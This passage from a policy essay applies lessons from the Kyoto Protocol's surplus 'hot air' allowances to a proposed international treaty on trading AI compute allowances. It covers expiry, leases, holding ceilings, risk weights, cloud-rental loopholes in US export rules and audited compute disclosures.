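- Only countries with a target for the second period could trade old AAUs. This shut out Russia, with almost 6 billion of them.
- A government could carry over each of the two main kinds of project credit only up to 2.5% of its first allocation, and could not carry over forest credits at all.
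- If a country's new allocation exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010, the registry would cancel the excess.

The 2% limit applied to buyers, so a seller could sell its whole reserve if it found enough buyers. Australia, Japan, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Norway and Switzerland prevented this by declaring that they would not buy old AAUs for their own compliance. Japan gave up little by doing so, since it had declined a second target, but it had been the largest buyer.

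The European Union declared only that its own climate laws did not allow the use of carried-over AAUs. Kollmuss points out that European companies had about 2 billion unused allowances in the EU's carbon market, each with a matching AAU, so as many as 2 billion old AAUs might still enter the new period to back those allowances.

The last rule in the list, Article 3.7ter of the amended protocol, was the only one that dealt with new hot air. The table shows its projected effect in millions of AAUs.

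| | New allocation per year | Average emissions per year, 2008–10 | Cancelled over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 706 | 390 | 2,532 |
| Kazakhstan | 342 | 255 | 695 |
| Belarus | 122 | 89 | 265 |
| Australia | 556 | 547 | 76 |
| European Union, jointly | 4,622 | 4,777 | 0 |

Ukraine would have gone from a new surplus of 2.1 billion units to a shortage of 417 million. It could not have covered the shortage with its 2.6 billion old AAUs, because those could be used only for emissions above the allocation it had asked for, and its expected emissions of 442 million tonnes a year were below that. If Ukraine had accepted a stricter target, with an allocation of 390 million a year, it could have covered the whole shortage with old AAUs and perhaps sold some of the rest.

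Ukraine rejected any limit on what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Most other governments regarded AAUs as a currency that existed only for meeting Kyoto targets. The protocol allowed both readings, so a compute treaty should specify in its first draft whether allowances are sovereign property or only a means of meeting targets.

Ukraine also had reason to feel singled out. The European Union applied Article 3.7ter to its members as a group and so had no units to cancel. If it had applied the rule to each country separately, its members would have lost 2.7 billion units, including 723 million from Romania, whose allocation exceeded its emissions by nearly as large a proportion as Ukraine's.

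Russia also objected, although it did not intend to take a new target. The conference president declared the package adopted over the objections of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. At the next talks, in June 2013, the three countries blocked the agenda of one of the two standing negotiating bodies, which lost the whole two-week session.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan never ratified the amendment. They accounted for 98% of the units that Article 3.7ter was expected to cancel, so the rule cancelled very little. Their surplus stayed off the market because a country without a target could not sell.

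### Old units and new hot air under the Paris Agreement

Kyoto had no third commitment period, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 did not create new AAUs. Under Paris each country writes its own pledge. Governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021 that a transfer between countries must represent climate action from 2021 onwards, which excludes AAUs. They still allowed some older credits from Clean Development Mechanism projects registered since 2013. Australia dropped its plan to count its Kyoto surplus towards its 2030 target in late 2020.

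A pledge can still be as lenient as a Kyoto target. Suppose a country promises to emit no more than 100 tonnes and expects to emit 80 whatever it does. If it sells credits for 15 tonnes, it must add 15 to its counted emissions, which brings them to 95. That is within its limit, so it keeps its promise while the buyer emits 15 tonnes more. Joint Implementation went wrong in this way in countries with spare AAUs.

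In 2020 Russia pledged to keep its 2030 emissions at or below 70% of the 1990 level, counting the carbon that its forests absorb. By that measure, its emissions were already at about half the 1990 level.

The conditions for hot air have returned, but no government has sold a national surplus on Kyoto's scale. Trade between governments began very slowly. In the first transfer, in January 2024, Switzerland bought 1,916 tonnes of emission reductions from electric buses in Bangkok. Governments at Glasgow also required the registry of the UN-run crediting mechanism to cancel 2% of new credits when it issues them.

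Guyana's forest credits are a harder case. Guyana has cleared little of its forest, and the crediting standard it uses lets such countries earn credits even if deforestation doesn't fall. Airlines buy these credits to meet their obligations under a UN aviation scheme. A critic can call the credits hot air, but Guyana can answer that it might start clearing forest without the money from selling them. A country that has never built data centres could make a similar argument for its compute allowances.

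### Why compute should not copy Article 3.7ter

Negotiators of a compute treaty should be most wary of Doha's rule on new surplus. If no country could receive more than its recent use, India's allowance under a population rule would fall from 18 units to under 2, while the United States would still get only 4. The world's allowances would total at most 32 units, and no country would have any to spare, so the United States couldn't buy enough to return to its present 72. For most countries, the hot air and the fair share are the same units, so the rule would remove both.

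The other Doha rules transfer more easily, and they can be combined with some that Kyoto never tried.

### Expiry and leases

If unused allowances expire at the end of the year, nobody can save them for one large burst of computing. In the earlier example of saving, A and B could use 300 units in the sixth year, but with expiry they could use only 100.

Expiry weakens sellers' bargaining position, because buyers can wait until December, when sellers must take whatever price they can get for spare allowances. A treaty could soften the rule by letting countries save a small part of their allowances, as Doha did with project credits. If the limit were 2.5% of a country's allocation, B could save 1.25 units a year.

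The treaty could also reduce the amount of compute an allowance covers the longer it is saved. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, an allowance saved for a year would have to cover only 35% of its original amount of compute to be worth no more to a developer than when the treaty issued it. This rule is more unusual than expiry and harder to explain, but it leaves sellers some choice about when to sell.

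A limit on how far ahead a government may sell allowances addresses a different worry, that it will sell those belonging to its successors. Annual leases give the most protection but raise costs for whoever has to build. An H100 costs roughly $31,000, or about $0.71 an hour over five years of continuous use. An owner sure of only one year would have to recover $3.54 an hour. The real difference would be smaller because the owner could resell or move the chip, but a buyer facing that risk will still offer less for the allowance.

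Five-year leases with staggered end dates might be a fair compromise. If B leased out its 40 units in five equal blocks, 8 units would come back each year. B could raise its own use gradually, and A would never have to switch off everything at once.

### Ceilings on a buyer's holdings

A ceiling on holdings is the most direct way to address the fear of concentrated power. If no country may hold more than 60 of the 100 units, A can buy 10 from B and must then stop. B earns less, partly because it sells fewer units and partly because its biggest customer can no longer bid.

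Governments would find it very hard to agree on the level of a ceiling. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so a 40% ceiling would require it to give up 32% of the world total, whatever price it was offered. A ceiling above 72% would change nothing at first. Governments would also have to decide whether to apply the ceiling to countries, companies or both, since a country under its limit can contain one company that owns nearly all of its compute.

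The United States already applies something like a ceiling to China. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets conditions for licences to export certain chips there. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers take 100,000 of a chip, China and Macau can have up to 50,000, a third of the combined total. The limit rises whenever American purchases do. It applies to new shipments of each product and does not count the chips China already has, so it restrains only the growth of China's chip stock relative to that of the United States.

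### A per-run threshold and partial cancellation

A limit on the size of single training runs can stay in force alongside trade, to stop a buyer from putting all its purchased allowances into one giant run. To enforce this limit, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. The obvious way to evade it, which Christoph names, is to split a workload into pieces that each stay below the threshold.

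A treaty could also cancel part of every sale, as the UN mechanism does with its 2%. If the registry cancelled a quarter, B would give up 40 units and A would receive 30. Total use would be 90, which is 10 below the cap but still 30 more than without trade. Only cancelling the whole sale would keep use at 60. When B's units are idle,

increase in total use = units given up × (1 − share cancelled).

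No one can tell from the registry which units were idle and which were used. If B had closed data centres to free its 40 units, the same rule would cut total use by 10 and penalise B for a real reduction. Cancelling a small share works reasonably well as a tax on trade but does little to remove hot air.

### Risk weights

Expiry, ceilings and cancellation treat every unit of compute alike. Christoph's proposal of February 2026 would instead weight each unit by the developer's risk, so a riskier developer would surrender more allowances for the same compute. Suppose a developer wants to run 30 units and an allowance costs 40. With a weight of 1.5, it needs 45 allowances and pays 1,800. If better safeguards lowered its weight to 0.9, it would need 27 and pay 1,080. The developer would therefore save money with any safeguards that earned the lower weight and cost less than 720.

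Christoph bases the weight on safeguards and the potential for misuse. A treaty could also let it rise with the size of the user, which would meet the f(c) test directly. Say the weight is the user's compute divided by 30. A user with 30 units has a weight of 1, and a user with 60 has a weight of 2. The number of allowances a user must surrender is then

c × (c ÷ 30) = c² ÷ 30.

Before any sale, A and B each run 30 units and surrender 30 allowances. If A buys all of B's allowances, it has 60 but can run only 42.4 units, because 42.4² ÷ 30 is about 60. The sum of the squares is 1,800, the same as before the sale. If risk rises with the square of compute, this weight makes the cap limit total risk instead of total compute, so trade can no longer increase total risk.

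It also gives companies a strong reason to split up, at least on paper. One company running 60 units would need 120 allowances, while six subsidiaries running 10 each would need 20 in total. The registry would have to trace who controls whom, which tax authorities have tried to do for decades with mixed results.

The regulator that sets the weights has more power than whoever sets the cap. If A's regulator halved the weight of every company in A, the same allowances would cover twice as much compute, as if the regulator had issued more of them. Governments with spare AAUs did something similar when they approved doubtful Joint Implementation projects.

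Christoph proposes that independent evaluators inform the weights and suggests that countries recognise one another's audits. Recognition saves developers from repeating the same tests, but it also lets them look for the most lenient evaluator. A poor country with no evaluators might receive a high weight by default. Its allowances would then cover less compute at home than abroad, which would push it to sell them. Christoph's plan to spend auction revenue on audit capacity in such countries would help.

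An international body could set the weights, but its staff would need to examine the most advanced models closely, and rival governments would resist that for the reasons Carlsmith gives.

Christoph points to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier loans. The comparison is good but not entirely encouraging, because regulators let large banks estimate the risk with their own models, and different banks produced very different weights for similar loans. In 2017 the regulators agreed that a bank's own models could not bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. A compute treaty could start with such a floor. Even a crude table of weights, fixed by the treaty and open to revision every year or two, might work better than a precise system that each government ran for its own companies.

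Christoph also accepts that using compute is not in itself harmful and that permits would be one of several safeguards. Small models trained for dangerous purposes would escape any weighting based on size.

### Renting around the limits

Most of these limits apply to transfers of allowances, and a company that rents chips abroad doesn't need a transfer. The table shows what the limits would achieve in the example if nobody could rent chips abroad.

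| Rule | Units A uses | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 60 |
| No country may hold more than 60 | 60 | 70 |
| A may buy half of its shortfall | 70 | 80 |
| The registry cancels a quarter of each sale | 80 | 90 |
| Free trade | 90 | 100 |

If A's companies can rent chips in B, B's allowances cover that use. Under the ceiling of 60, A buys 10 units and its companies rent another 30. If the registry cancels part of each sale, A buys nothing and its companies rent 40. Once B has enough data centres, A's companies end up with 90 units in every row, and total use is 100. The registry would still show every country within its limits. Expiry would still work, and so would a per-run threshold or a risk weight that followed the workload across borders.

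For years, American export controls did not cover remote use of chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip remotely in another country.

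The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS says it is meant to stop the use of remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on chips. The central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. As Morrison Foerster explain, it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent company in one of those countries.

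"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as one system count together. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later switches them to such customers. Operators that already served these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Two features of the rule would be useful in a treaty. It assigns compute to the customer's parent company, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Violators lose access to future chips, a penalty that an operator outside the United States can't ignore.

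However, the limit applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of twenty unconnected sites, 14,000 in total, without any site exceeding the limit. The chips would be awkward to use for training one large model but fine for many smaller jobs. A treaty that counted rented compute against an account for the customer's country would include the chips at all twenty sites.

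Companies had begun to set their own limits before the rule appeared. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, writes that Nvidia told data centre operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), Nvidia gave this guidance orally for new contracts, and it may not be compulsory.

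A quota of this kind limits the share of an operator's compute that Chinese companies can rent. This keeps the operator from depending mainly on Chinese customers, but it doesn't cap how much compute they get. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent them 49,000, about 65 times the threshold in the November rule, and if it doubled in size it could rent them 98,000.

After the rule, some suppliers went further than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. A seller that can't easily check whether a customer stays below 760 H100s may find it safer to forbid such rentals entirely. Under a compute treaty, small, lawful customers in poorer countries could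 lose access in the same way.

### Checking what bought compute is for

A seller might accept A's growth if the extra compute ran hospitals and offices, but not if it went into building more powerful AI. Enforcing that condition requires knowing how A's companies use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they spend on categories such as AI research, safety research and running models for customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. The AI Futures Project published the proposal on 10 November 2026 as a first step towards slowing AI development.

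The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and look for chips they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on both checks, because a company can evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. The search for hidden chips would also help detect false surpluses, in which a government sells allowances that its secret data centres should have used.

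Lifland writes about limits on companies and does not discuss trade between countries, so what follows is an inference. Suppose country A spends 25 of its 50 units on AI research and 25 on serving customers. It buys 25 more from country B and promises to use them only to serve customers. It can then serve its existing customers with B's units and spend all 50 of its own on research, doubling the compute it spends on research without breaking its promise.

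The condition must therefore cover all the compute A runs, including the units it had before the sale. A percentage cap would not be enough either, because the research it allows grows with A's total compute. Under the 10% cap on AI research that Lifland mentions, A could use 5 units for research before buying 40 from B and 9 afterwards. If B wants its sale to have no effect on A's research, the contract has to cap research at a fixed number of units, say 5, and the auditors have to check that number for the whole country.

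The categories are also less separate than they look. A company could do AI research with a model that it officially runs for customers and then use the results internally, or it could use another company's model for the same purpose. Lifland acknowledges both problems and has only "medium" confidence in the overall argument.

Verified disclosures could also make a per-run threshold more useful. If a treaty delays large training runs but lets research on better algorithms continue, unused improvements pile up, and the next approved run may bring a sudden jump in ability. Lifland calls this a software overhang. A limit on research compute would slow the build-up, and the auditors' reports would show whether companies complied.

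An auditor could confirm to B that A had stayed within its limit, so B would not need to see the reports itself. This fits Lifland's view that public disclosure is desirable but less important than verification. B could make each year's lease depend on the auditor's confirmation. If A broke the limit or refused the audit, the units would go back to B when the lease ended.
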